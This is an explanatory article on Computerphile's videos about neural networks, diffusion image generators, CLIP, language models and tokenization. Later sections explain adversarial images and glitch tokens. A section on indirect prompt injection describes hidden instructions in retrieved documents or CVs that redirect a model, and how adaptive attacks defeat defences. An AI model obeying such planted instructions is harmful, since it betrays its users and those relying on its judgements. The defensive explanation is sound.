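# Computerphile on machine learning, generative AI and large language models

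## The channel and its explanations of neural networks and image generation

Computerphile is a YouTube channel about computer science. The video journalist Brady Haran launched it in 2013 as a sister to Numberphile, his mathematics channel, but he has little involvement in making it, and Sean Riley films, edits and produces most episodes. In the blog post *Computerphile*, Stafford-Fraser (2017), who has been a guest on the channel, credited Riley with creating it and said it had nearly a million subscribers. In the second half of 2026 it had 2.58 million subscribers and 230 million views. vidIQ's *Computerphile YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) lists 850 videos as of May 2025, with an average length of just under 17 minutes.

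Episodes are casual interviews in which a researcher explains one idea to Riley, who stays behind the camera. The researcher usually draws the idea by hand while talking. One viewer admired a presenter for "doing all of this on 1980s printer paper". Many of the researchers work at the University of Nottingham, in the city where Haran began filming scientists, and the video descriptions link to the university's School of Computer Science.

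Mike Pound, who presents most of the episodes discussed here, is an associate professor in that school. Pound works on computer vision, the part of computer science that extracts information from images, and applies it mostly to plants. Much of the research measures their traits from pictures, according to the University of Nottingham's *Michael Pound*. In *Swift*, a Nottingham blog, Earl (2022) asked for a description in ten words or less, and Pound answered, "I use machine learning to quickly analyse biological images." So Pound trains image networks for a living, though not commercial image generators. Other Nottingham presenters on AI include Tim Muller, Alex Turner and Lewis Stuart, who works with Pound on 3D models of plants.

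### Neural networks and convolution

Pound's "Neural Network that Changes Everything" came out on 20 May 2016, according to TheTVDB's *Computerphile*, a user-maintained episode list. Its description there, "Years of work down the drain", refers to work on older methods of classifying images, which the convolutional neural network had overtaken. "Inside a Neural Network" followed on 30 June 2016, and "Deep Learning", on the same kind of network, followed on 6 June 2018.

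A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples rather than by hand. Its smallest unit, a neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

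Training uses the slope of a network's error to adjust its weights. A minimal network might have a single weight, *w* = 0.5, that multiplies the input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the network outputs 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so the error falls if *w* rises. Training therefore moves *w* a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9, the output becomes 1.8, and the error drops to 1.44. Real training repeats this over many examples, adjusting millions or billions of parameters at once. Thorsten Altenkirch, a Nottingham professor, coded the slopes in Python for "Slopes of Machine Learning" in June 2020.

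Images are awkward for a plain network of this kind. To a computer, a colour photograph is three tables of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. If the picture is 256 pixels square, a single neuron in the first layer needs 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 weights (Gundersen, 2017, *From Convolution to Neural Network*). A plain network must also learn to recognise a cat in the bottom-left corner separately from a cat in the top middle (artint.info, *8.4 Convolutional Neural Networks*). It makes no use of which pixels are neighbours, so it would do just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way.

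Convolution deals with both problems by sliding one small table of weights, a filter, over the whole image. At each position the computer multiplies each filter number by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, as Zhou, in *CNNs, Part 1*, sets out. The sum is one pixel of the output. Here is a patch of a grey image, dark on the left and brighter on the right, with a filter that responds to vertical edges:

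```
     image               filter          output

10 10 10 50 50         -1   0   1
10 10 10 50 50         -2   0   2       0  160  160
10 10 10 50 50         -1   0   1       0  160  160
10 10 10 50 50
```

In the leftmost position, the filter covers only values of 10. Its right column contributes 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 and its left column contributes −40, so the output is 0. One step to the right, the right column covers values of 50 and contributes 200, while the left column still contributes −40, so the output is 160. The filter therefore outputs zero in flat areas and large numbers at edges.

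This particular filter is the Sobel operator, to which Pound gave an episode in November 2015. Its designers chose the nine numbers by hand. In a convolutional network the numbers in the filters are parameters, and training finds them. A filter on a colour image needs 27 weights in place of 196,608, and because the same 27 apply everywhere, a cat's ear produces the same response wherever it is. Later layers run filters over the outputs of earlier ones and so can respond to larger and more complicated shapes. (Strictly, mathematicians flip the filter before they slide it and call the version above cross-correlation. Nothing hangs on this here, since training would just arrive at the flipped numbers.)

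The final layers of a classifier reduce all this to one score per label. Other tasks, such as image generation, need an image as output. "Encoder Decoder Network", released a week after the 2018 episode, covered the usual design for these tasks, in which one half of the network shrinks the image to a compact summary and the other half expands it back to full size.

### Making a picture out of noise

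In October 2017 the channel covered generative adversarial networks (GANs), one way of generating images. In a GAN, one network turns random numbers into a picture, a second tries to tell such pictures from real photographs, and the two train against each other. GANs are hard to train and prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of pictures. Pound explained the method that had displaced them in Computerphile's *How AI Image Generators Work (Stable Diffusion / Dall-E)* (2022), released on 4 October. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, the popular image generators at the time, are both diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Pound appears to have begun with a picture of a rabbit and added noise until only noise was left, according to Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the episode, which misnames the U-Net (an encoder-decoder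 network) as a "unit-shaped network".

In symbols, the noisy picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and $\epsilon$ is an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The step number $t$ runs from 1 to some final $T$, often 1,000, and $x_t$ is the image at that step. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the mix of image and noise. It starts near 1, when the picture is almost clean, and falls towards 0, when the picture is almost all noise. The designers choose how fast it falls, and this choice is called the noise schedule.

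For a pixel with the value 0.8 at a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the two square roots are $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t} = 0.8$ and $\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t} = 0.6$. If the random number for that pixel is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34.

During training, the computer picks an image and a random step, makes the noisy version, and feeds it to the network together with the step number. The network outputs a guess at the noise, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. The error is the squared difference between this guess and the noise actually added, and training reduces it using the same slopes as before. Training doesn't have to work through the steps in order, because the formula gives the noisy image at any step directly. The rabbit disappearing by degrees may suggest otherwise, but the simplification is harmless.

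A good guess at the noise also gives a guess at the picture. If the network's output for the pixel above is −0.4, rearranging the formula gives (0.34 − 0.6 × (−0.4)) / 0.8 = 0.725, fairly close to the true 0.8. Starting from pure noise and removing all of it in one step would produce a blur, because a very noisy input is compatible with a huge number of pictures, and the guess with the smallest average error is something like the average of them all. The generator instead puts back slightly less noise than it took out, runs the network again to get a somewhat sharper picture, and repeats until no noise is left.

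Adding fresh random noise back during generation improves the pictures considerably, according to Video Highlight's *But how do AI images and videos actually work*, a summary of another channel's explainer. Methods differ in how much of the noise they add back is fresh and how much is the noise the network has just predicted.

The same starting noise produces a horse with one prompt and a frog on stilts with another. Everything horse-like about the first picture comes from the model's parameters, which were learned from the training images. One viewer's comparison to a sculptor chipping away stone until he finds the horse inside is therefore misleading, because the noise contains no hidden picture.

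The prompt enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text so that similar texts get similar lists. During training the network receives the embedding of each image's caption along with the noisy image, so its guess at the noise comes to depend on the words. By itself this tends to produce pictures that fit the prompt only loosely. The remedy has the clumsy name of classifier-free guidance. At every step the generator runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

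$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $c$ is the embedding of the prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise estimate that the generator uses. The user can set the guidance scale $w$. At $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary guess with the prompt, while common settings for Stable Diffusion are around 7.5. If the guess for some pixel is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.22 with it, guidance at 7.5 makes it 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.35. High values make the picture follow the prompt closely, but they reduce variety and sometimes make the colours look less natural. One network can do both runs because its trainers blanked out the caption for a fraction of the training images.

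The most substantial simplification, which a viewer caught in the comments, is the description of noise being added to pixels. Stable Diffusion first uses a separate encoder-decoder network, an autoencoder, to compress the image into a smaller table of numbers (the latent). All the noising and denoising happens there, and the decoder turns the final latent into a picture. A picture 512 pixels square, the size McCormick (2022) uses to explain the system, has 786,432 numbers, while its latent has 16,384. Every formula above still holds with latents in place of pixels, so a viewer who missed this has the right idea of how diffusion works but can't explain why Stable Diffusion ran on a home computer. Viewers also asked for the code, and Pound went through it on 20 October 2022 in "Stable Diffusion in Code".

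### CLIP, or how words get attached to pictures

Another commenter under the first episode asked how the system recognises that a picture "now looks like a frog on stilts", and guessed that the real complexity was there. The criticism was fair, since saying that the network also receives an embedding explains very little without saying where the embedding comes from. Pound addressed the question on 25 April 2024 in "How AI 'Understands' Images (CLIP)".

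CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gives images and captions embeddings in one shared space. Rob Miles had introduced embeddings to the channel in October 2019 with "Vectoring Words", where each word becomes a list of numbers. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into such a list and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images from the web with their captions. The score for how well an image and a text fit together is the cosine similarity of their embeddings,

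$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $u$ is the image's list and $v$ the text's, $u \cdot v$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and the bars denote a list's length as an arrow in space. The score is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

Training needs mismatches as well as matches, or the two networks could get a perfect score by giving everything the same embedding. The mismatches need no extra data, because each image can be compared with the other images' captions. Three images and their three captions give nine similarities, and training raises the three for true pairs and lowers the six for mismatches. OpenAI did this with 32,768 pairs at a time, which gives over a billion mismatches per batch. Some of these are not really mismatches, because a batch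 that large contains many pictures of dogs, and "my dog on the beach" may suit several of them. The method counts them as wrong anyway, which seems to do little damage with this much data.

CLIP can also label images with little extra work. Ontario Tech University's *CLIP* (2026), a course lesson, starts by contrasting older classifiers, which had a fixed list of categories, with CLIP, which lets the user write the list. Suppose the user writes "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a rabbit", and a picture's similarities to them are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20. The label is "cat" because it has the highest score. To get probabilities, CLIP divides each score by a small constant set in training (0.01), raises *e* to each result, and divides each of the three numbers by their total. This turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability, so cat comes out at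 99.7 per cent.

This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trained the model on examples of the task of sorting cats from dogs and rabbits. CLIP's training data still included a great many pictures of cats among its 400 million captioned images. The channel's next AI episode, two weeks later, is based on a paper about how far CLIP's performance depends on the number of such pictures.

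The title rightly puts "Understands" in quotation marks. OpenCV, an open-source computer-vision project, lists counting among CLIP's weaknesses. The model can match a picture to "apples" but can't reliably match it to "three apples". It is also poor at fine distinctions, such as between two model years of the same car. CLIP doesn't generate images either. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used only its text encoder, which supplied the embedding $c$ in the guidance formula, and the diffusion network generated the image.

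### Video, likenesses and 3D

Later episodes, mostly presented by Stuart, use the same techniques. In May 2025 he built "MikeBot3000", an artificial Mike Pound, with open-source tools. TheTVDB's *How Generative AI Video Works* (2025) lists the 28-minute follow-up of 5 September on the methods behind generated video.

A video is a stack of images that have to be consistent with one another. Running an image generator separately for each frame fails because each run produces a different frog. According to *How Generative AI Video Works*, a machine-made summary from Summify, the episode solves this with attention, an operation that lets the numbers for one part of the video depend on those for any other part. The model cuts the video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a few frames, and denoises them all together, so the frog in the air can match the frog that was on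 the ground a second earlier.

The 2022 explanation could leave out compression, but it is unavoidable for video. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Sander Dieleman gave the example of a 30-second high-definition clip at 30 frames a second, which comes to several gigabytes of raw pixels for a single training example. Ordinary video formats would shrink the clip, but they obscure the structure that a generative model needs, so developers train an autoencoder and work on its latents.

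The next step was putting a particular person into the video. On 16 October 2025 Stuart discussed Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and what Episode Calendar gives as the reason that cloning somebody needs no "huge retraining job": a LoRA. The letters stand for low-rank adaptation. A layer's weights form a large table $W$, and full retraining would change every entry. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds a correction that is the product of two thin tables,

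$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Let $B$ have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as $W$, but training only has to set the 65,536 numbers in $B$ and $A$, 1/256 as many as $W$ holds. This limits the correction to a fairly simple kind, which is usually enough for one face or one drawing style. Sora 2 itself may or may not work this way, since a model can also take footage of the person as an extra input, which requires no new training.

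Generating 3D objects was difficult because the web has billions of captioned pictures but nothing comparable in 3D models. TheTVDB's *Generating 3D Models with Diffusion* (2026), which describes the episode of 29 January 2026, uses the earlier example again to describe the 3D dataset as "too small to create models of frogs on stilts". Summify's *Generating 3D Models with Diffusion* (2026) describes a way around this shortage called score distillation, which uses a 2D model and was introduced by a system named DreamFusion. The computer starts with a shapeless 3D scene, renders it from a random angle, adds noise to the rendering and has an image generator predict that noise, given the prompt. The difference between the predicted and the added noise indicates how the rendering should change to look more like a frog on stilts. The computer adjusts the scene accordingly, then repeats the process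 from other angles thousands of times.

The process uses no 3D examples, which is ingenious but also a weakness. The image generator evaluates one view at a time, and pictures of frogs mostly show the face, so the finished frog may well have a face on both sides. Stuart and Pound knew such limits from their own research. In *PlantDreamer*, Hartley, Stuart, Pound and colleagues (2025) found that existing 3D generators did worse on plants than on general objects, and built a specialised system to generate plants realistic enough to help measure real ones.

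## Language models and the inputs that make models fail

The channel began covering language models well before diffusion. In October 2017, Pound discussed a network that generated YouTube comments. The main run of episodes on language models began on 26 June 2019 with Rob Miles, then at the University of Nottingham.

### Predicting the next token

Miles's subject that summer was GPT-2, a model from OpenAI. The letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer". Such a model takes in a text and gives a probability for every chunk that could come next, which is also how Project Shift's *Transformers (GPT)*, a course page, defines it. The chunks are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Durham University's *Generative AI* has an example in which GPT-4 splits nine words into eleven tokens:

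```
If| you| need| a| program|matic| interface| for| token|izing| text
```

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. To build its vocabulary, developers start with single characters (strictly, bytes), find the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, add the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeat. After tens of thousands of merges, common words have their own tokens, while rare words are still split into pieces. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

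Tokenization causes some odd weaknesses. According to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), these include poor arithmetic, poor performance in languages other than English and GPT-2's trouble with Python code. In arithmetic, a tokenizer may cut 12345 into "123" and "45", so the digits of two numbers don't line up as they do on paper. Some newer models avoid this by splitting numbers into single digits. A commenter on *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked Gemma, Mistral and Grok and found that all three do this.

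Suppose the text so far is "If you need a programmatic interface for token". The model looks up an embedding for each of the nine tokens. By itself the embedding of " token" can't distinguish a piece of text from a token of affection, and this is where attention comes in. From each token's numbers the network computes three lists, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using tables of weights that training has set. The new numbers for token $i$ are a weighted average of the values of that token and all the earlier ones:

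$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. If the exponents for " token" are 2 with " interface", 0 with " need" and 0 with " a", and we ignore the other tokens, then " interface" gets a weight of 79 per cent and the other two just over 10 per cent each. The numbers for " token" now contain a good deal of " interface", which points to the computing sense. A GPT model runs many such operations side by side in each of dozens of layers, which alternate with layers of ordinary neurons.

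Older methods had trouble with long texts, according to Summify's *AI Language Models & Transformers*, a machine-made summary of the June 2019 episode. The simplest counted which word tends to follow the last few. Recurrent networks took one word at a time and carried everything forward in a single list of numbers, so information about early words tended to get lost. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, which compares all positions in a text directly. Transformers can also train on every position at once, which made much larger models practical.

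At the end the model has one score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "izing" scores 3, "ization" 2 and "s" 0.5, and the other scores are low enough to ignore. The conversion that CLIP uses (raise *e* to each score, divide by the total) gives probabilities of 69, 25 and 6 per cent. The program picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Because the draw is random, GPT-2 gave a different response each time to the same input, as Boing Boing's *Computerphile explains the fascinating AI storyteller, GPT-2* (2019) noted.

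Pretraining needs no human labels, because every text already contains its next tokens. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If that token is "izing", to which the model gave 69 per cent, the error is 0.37. A probability of 6 per cent would have given an error of 2.8.

In "Unicorn AI", on 4 July 2019, Miles discussed a news story GPT-2 had invented about unicorns in a South American valley. OpenAI had held back the full model over "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and released a smaller one with 345 million parameters. Three weeks after the episode, Miles gave reasons why withholding the full model might not have been just a publicity stunt. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2, and could do some basic arithmetic. "It seems like size does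 matter", the channel wrote of Miles's episode that July, according to TheTVDB's *Computerphile*.

A model that only continues text may respond to a question with more questions. ChatGPT, which Miles covered on 1 February 2023, is the same kind of model with post-training that makes a helpful answer the likely continuation. Two weeks later Pound explained a University of Maryland proposal for marking such a model's output so that others can detect it. At each step, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into two halves, and the generator slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one half. A person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 from the favoured half, give or take about 7. A text with 140 almost certainly came from the model, although no single sentence would be enough to show this.

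### What it costs to reread everything

An agent is a language model in a loop. The model can output requests for actions such as opening a file, and the program around it carries them out and adds the results to the text. The channel explained why this gets expensive in "Why AI Tokens are so Expensive", which Summify's *Computerphile* page dates to 2 July 2026.

Every call to the model includes the whole text so far. The table below uses the token counts in Summify's *Why AI Tokens are so Expensive* for a simple bug fix, with 3,000 tokens as a guess for the opening instructions.

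| Call | Added since the previous call | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | instructions (3,000), user's request (200) | 3,200 |
| 2 | model's reasoning and file request (2,100), first file (5,000) | 10,300 |
| 3 | model's reasoning and file request (2,100), second file (4,000) | 16,400 |

The text is only 16,400 tokens long by the end, but the three calls together used 29,900 input tokens. Longer instructions or a few more steps increase this quickly, and the episode's total was 55,000 to 60,000. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, ten steps use 275,000 input tokens and twenty use 1,050,000, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the input. In a real case from the episode, somebody used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to recreate the starfield screensaver from Windows 3.11. Five or six prompts used 2 million input tokens and produced 47,000 output tokens.

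The model runs once for every token it produces, not just once per call, so rereading all the text each time would take even more computation than this. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by storing each token's key and value, which depend only on the text before it and so don't change as the text grows. Each new token still has to be compared with all the stored keys, and storing the keys and values takes up memory on expensive chips. If the user is away for too long, the provider may delete the stored keys and values and have to compute them again.

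Flat monthly fees had hidden all this from users until Copilot began charging by the token. The episode recommended short questions and code completion for jobs that don't need an agent.

### Images that fool a classifier

Turner presented the channel's episode on fooling image classifiers, released on 27 July 2022. According to TheTVDB's *Tricking AI Image Recognition* (2022), the classifiers' object detection is "far from perfect", and they don't recognise things the way people do.

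The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Researchers added a faint layer of noise, and a network that had correctly labelled the original now labelled it a gibbon. To a person the two pictures look the same. The Next Web (2020) describes a trial-and-error way of making such adversarial examples, in which a program adjusts pixels, checks how the network's confidence changes and keeps going. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who published the panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), had a method that takes a single step:

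$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The image is $x$, its correct label is $y$, the network's parameters are $\theta$ and its error is $J$. $\nabla_x J$ is the slope of the error with respect to the pixels, whereas training uses the slope with respect to the parameters. Its sign shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the error. The sign function keeps only this direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the error. For the panda, $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

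Such small changes can alter the label because their effects add up. A picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of them by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products. Changing one number by 0.007 moves the total by only 0.00007. But if every number changes by that amount in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 196,608 × 0.00007, or almost 14, which could easily outweigh the evidence for "panda". Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically move the total by about 0.03. This is why a classifier can handle a grainy photograph and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

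The paper argued that real networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them over short distances for the same thing to happen. The success of such a crude formula is decent evidence for this. The paper also suggested a defence: generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network the right labels for them. On handwritten digits, this cut one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, which is a big improvement but still a high error rate for a very easy task.

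The cryptographer Adi Shamir also calls these networks fragile in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Can You Tell Cats Apart from Guacamole?*, which raises concerns about cars that read traffic signs and systems that read medical scans. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, starts with a change that makes a classifier mistake a bear for a truck, then turns to experiments on human viewers. As the title indicates, the speaker thinks some of the effect carries over to people. If so, the difference between the networks' vision and ours is at least partly one of degree.

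### Glitch tokens

A token can't be adjusted slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, because it is either there or not. Some single tokens are still enough to make a model fail. Miles presented "Glitch Tokens" on 7 March 2023, a month after Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published their discovery of these tokens. Fox recounts the episode in *the mystery of peter todd*. The two researchers had been grouping GPT tokens by their embeddings when they noticed a cluster of very strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd". When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

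Many of the strings were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together by posting one number at a time. The programmer Simon Willison cites " davidjl", which appears to be part of davidjl123, the username of someone who had posted there more than 163,000 times. The data used to build the tokenizer presumably included this forum, and a name that occurs so often gets its own token. The model was then trained on a different selection of text, in which the name hardly appeared.

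If a token doesn't occur in a text, the error on that text doesn't depend on the token's embedding, so the slope is zero and the embedding doesn't change. After pretraining, the embedding for " SolidGoldMagikarp" was still more or less the random numbers it started with. When a user typed the name, the later layers received an input unlike any they had learned to handle.

Willison's favourite theory of the odd replies, from a commenter on Hacker News, is that these embeddings all lie near the centre of the embedding space and the model can't tell them apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because a chatbot given " davidjl" replied as though asked about "JDL", and offered the Jewish Defense League and "Java Development Language" as possible meanings. Those letters occur in the name, so the model had apparently learned a little about that token.

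The author of *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* later went through a long list from the discoverers and found the source of almost every entry. Some of the strings had never been anybody's name. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives each token's number in the vocabulary and how often it occurs in training text:

```
number    token                 occurrences

42066     Nitrome                    8
42089     TheNitrome                 0
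42090     TheNitromeFan              0
42202     GoldMagikarp               0
43453     SolidGoldMagikarp          0
37444     petertodd                 29
```

TheNitromeFan was another counter. The tokenizer built a token for the name by merging smaller pieces, which left "TheNitrome" in the vocabulary as a by-product. Tokens are numbered in the order they were merged, and these two have adjacent numbers. Whenever the full name occurs, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the model almost never receives "TheNitrome" by itself. Such leftover tokens can go untrained even if the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same data.

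Other glitch tokens come from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, one of the discoverers' follow-up posts, pointed out that the game's English-speaking players talk mostly on one part of Reddit and on the chat service Discord, so the same explanation probably applies.

Later work made the search systematic. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo looked for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of tokens that can't have occurred in training, then tested each candidate by asking the model to repeat it. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models, typically 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary, or 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. Most users will never type one of these tokens. The fix is fairly easy in principle, because before training the next model, developers can clean the tokenizer's data and drop rare tokens.

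### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, which Pound took up on 27 February 2025, has no such fix. Developers often give a model text that its user didn't write. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, which Pound had explained in September 2024, a program looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Whoever wrote those documents may have put instructions in them. Kai Greshake and colleagues described such attacks in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. In *Compromising LLMs*, Willison called their paper the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen.

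The flaw in the title of Computerphile's *Generative AI's Greatest Flaw* (2025) is indirect prompt injection. The episode's official description includes Pound's comparison: "it is like SQL Injection, except not..."

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website might look up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types into a ready-made SQL command. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a name, a careless site will run it, and a stranger can then read or change the whole database. Tom Scott covered this attack on the channel in 2013, and Pound demonstrated it in 2016. Prompt injection is similar because in both cases a developer joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, and the system can't tell where one ends and the other begins. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces the flaw back to the telephone network, where callers could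 once control the switches by whistling the right tones. The phone company eventually stopped this by moving its control signals to a separate channel.

Parameterised queries are the database equivalent of the separate channel. The site first sends the command with a gap in it, then sends the visitor's text. The database has already parsed the command by then, so it treats anything in the gap as a name, even if it looks like SQL.

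A language model has no separate place for data. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved document all become one sequence of tokens, and attention lets any of them affect what comes next. This is the main point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can mark the document as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. Both help, but they only make the model less likely to follow those instructions, whereas a database can enforce a rule that data is never run as instructions. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

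Test results support this. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that marking the untrusted text cut the success rate of attacks from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences, including this one, with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve, although the original tests of the majority had found rates near zero. The panda example applies here too, because a defence that copes with a fixed set of attacks has only passed something like the random-noise test, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for the one direction that works. Filters for known phrases are weaker still, since there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

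The more promising approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in the wrong text, and to limit what it can do when that happens. David C quotes a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers, for example, shouldn't also be able to send out company files. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, built a more flexible version in 2025. One model is given only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another reads the untrusted text but can't take any actions, and ordinary code checks where each piece of information is allowed to go. With a guarantee of security, the system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.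 That seems a small loss, at least for jobs that can be planned without first reading the documents.

Limiting what a model can do doesn't help when the attacker only wants to influence its answer. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The model needs no privileges to give a bad CV a high score. The recruiter can have somebody read the CVs as well, which gives up much of the saving, or accept that some candidates will cheat. David C advises that systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

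## The argument of "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?"

On 9 May 2024, two weeks after explaining CLIP, Pound discussed how far that kind of training can go. He wanted to see evidence for the popular hope that a big enough network, trained on enough pairs of images and text, will eventually be good at everything, including things it has hardly seen. He presented a paper from the previous month, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), whose findings suggest otherwise.

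Pound also drew possible curves of performance against the number of training examples. In the exciting scenario, performance takes off as the data grows. In the scenario that fits the paper, it rises quickly and then flattens, so each further improvement takes more data than the last. He concluded that with the methods of the time, adding more data would at some point stop being worthwhile. He left open whether better methods could get around this.

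The episode's title and official description are less careful. The word "peaked" in the title implies that nothing would improve afterwards. The description refers to "diminishing returns from larger and larger generative AI models", which is a claim about the size of models, whereas the paper is mainly about data. The University of Nottingham's *Have we reached peak generative AI*, a notice of Pound's interview with the broadcaster France 24 a week later, puts the question better. It describes Pound as one of those asking whether AI will keep getting smarter without a major breakthrough, given its "exponential hunger for data".

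### Counting what the models had seen

Udandarao and colleagues investigated how much of the "zero-shot" ability of models such as CLIP depends on how often a concept appeared in their training data.

The researchers first collected 4,029 concepts from 27 datasets used to test models. Of these, 17 test classification, 2 test retrieval (finding the picture for a caption, or the reverse) and 8 test image generation. Most concepts are objects, such as a tench, but some are activities, such as brushing teeth, or settings, such as an abbey. For example, they took "man" and "hat" from the test caption "A man is wearing a hat".

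Then they counted how many pretraining samples contain each concept. For captions, a program reduced every word to its dictionary form and looked for the concept's name. For images, they used RAM++, a model that tags pictures with labels from a given list, and accepted a tag only if RAM++ gave it a high probability. They counted a sample towards a concept's frequency only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. This check mattered because in 5 to 36 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had no concept in common. The dataset with the most mismatches came from the photo site Flickr, where people tend to write about the occasion rather than what the photograph shows.

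The counts covered five pretraining datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million pairs. The team compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models, including several versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Ten times the data for the same gain

Performance on a concept rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

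Here $n$ is the number of pretraining samples that contain the concept, $a$ is the accuracy after a single sample, and $b$ is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in $n$ adds to the accuracy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose $b$ is 10 and a model recognises a particular bird 40 per cent of the time after 100 examples. With 10,000 examples it reaches 60 per cent. The next 20 points need a million examples, and the 20 after that need 100 million. One more example adds about 0.04 points when the model has seen 100, and a hundredth of that when it has seen 10,000. The "exponential" in the paper's title refers to this need to multiply the data for each equal gain in accuracy.

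The real figures look much like this. Udandarao and colleagues tested four versions of one CLIP design with about 150 million parameters, each trained on a different dataset. The table gives each version's average classification accuracy, in per cent, with columns grouping concepts by how often they occur in its training dataset.

| Pretraining dataset | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
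|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4 | 12 | 17 | 27 | 39 |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16 | 26 | 32 | 46 | 57 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 21 | 25 | 30 | 39 | 46 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 52 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 71 |

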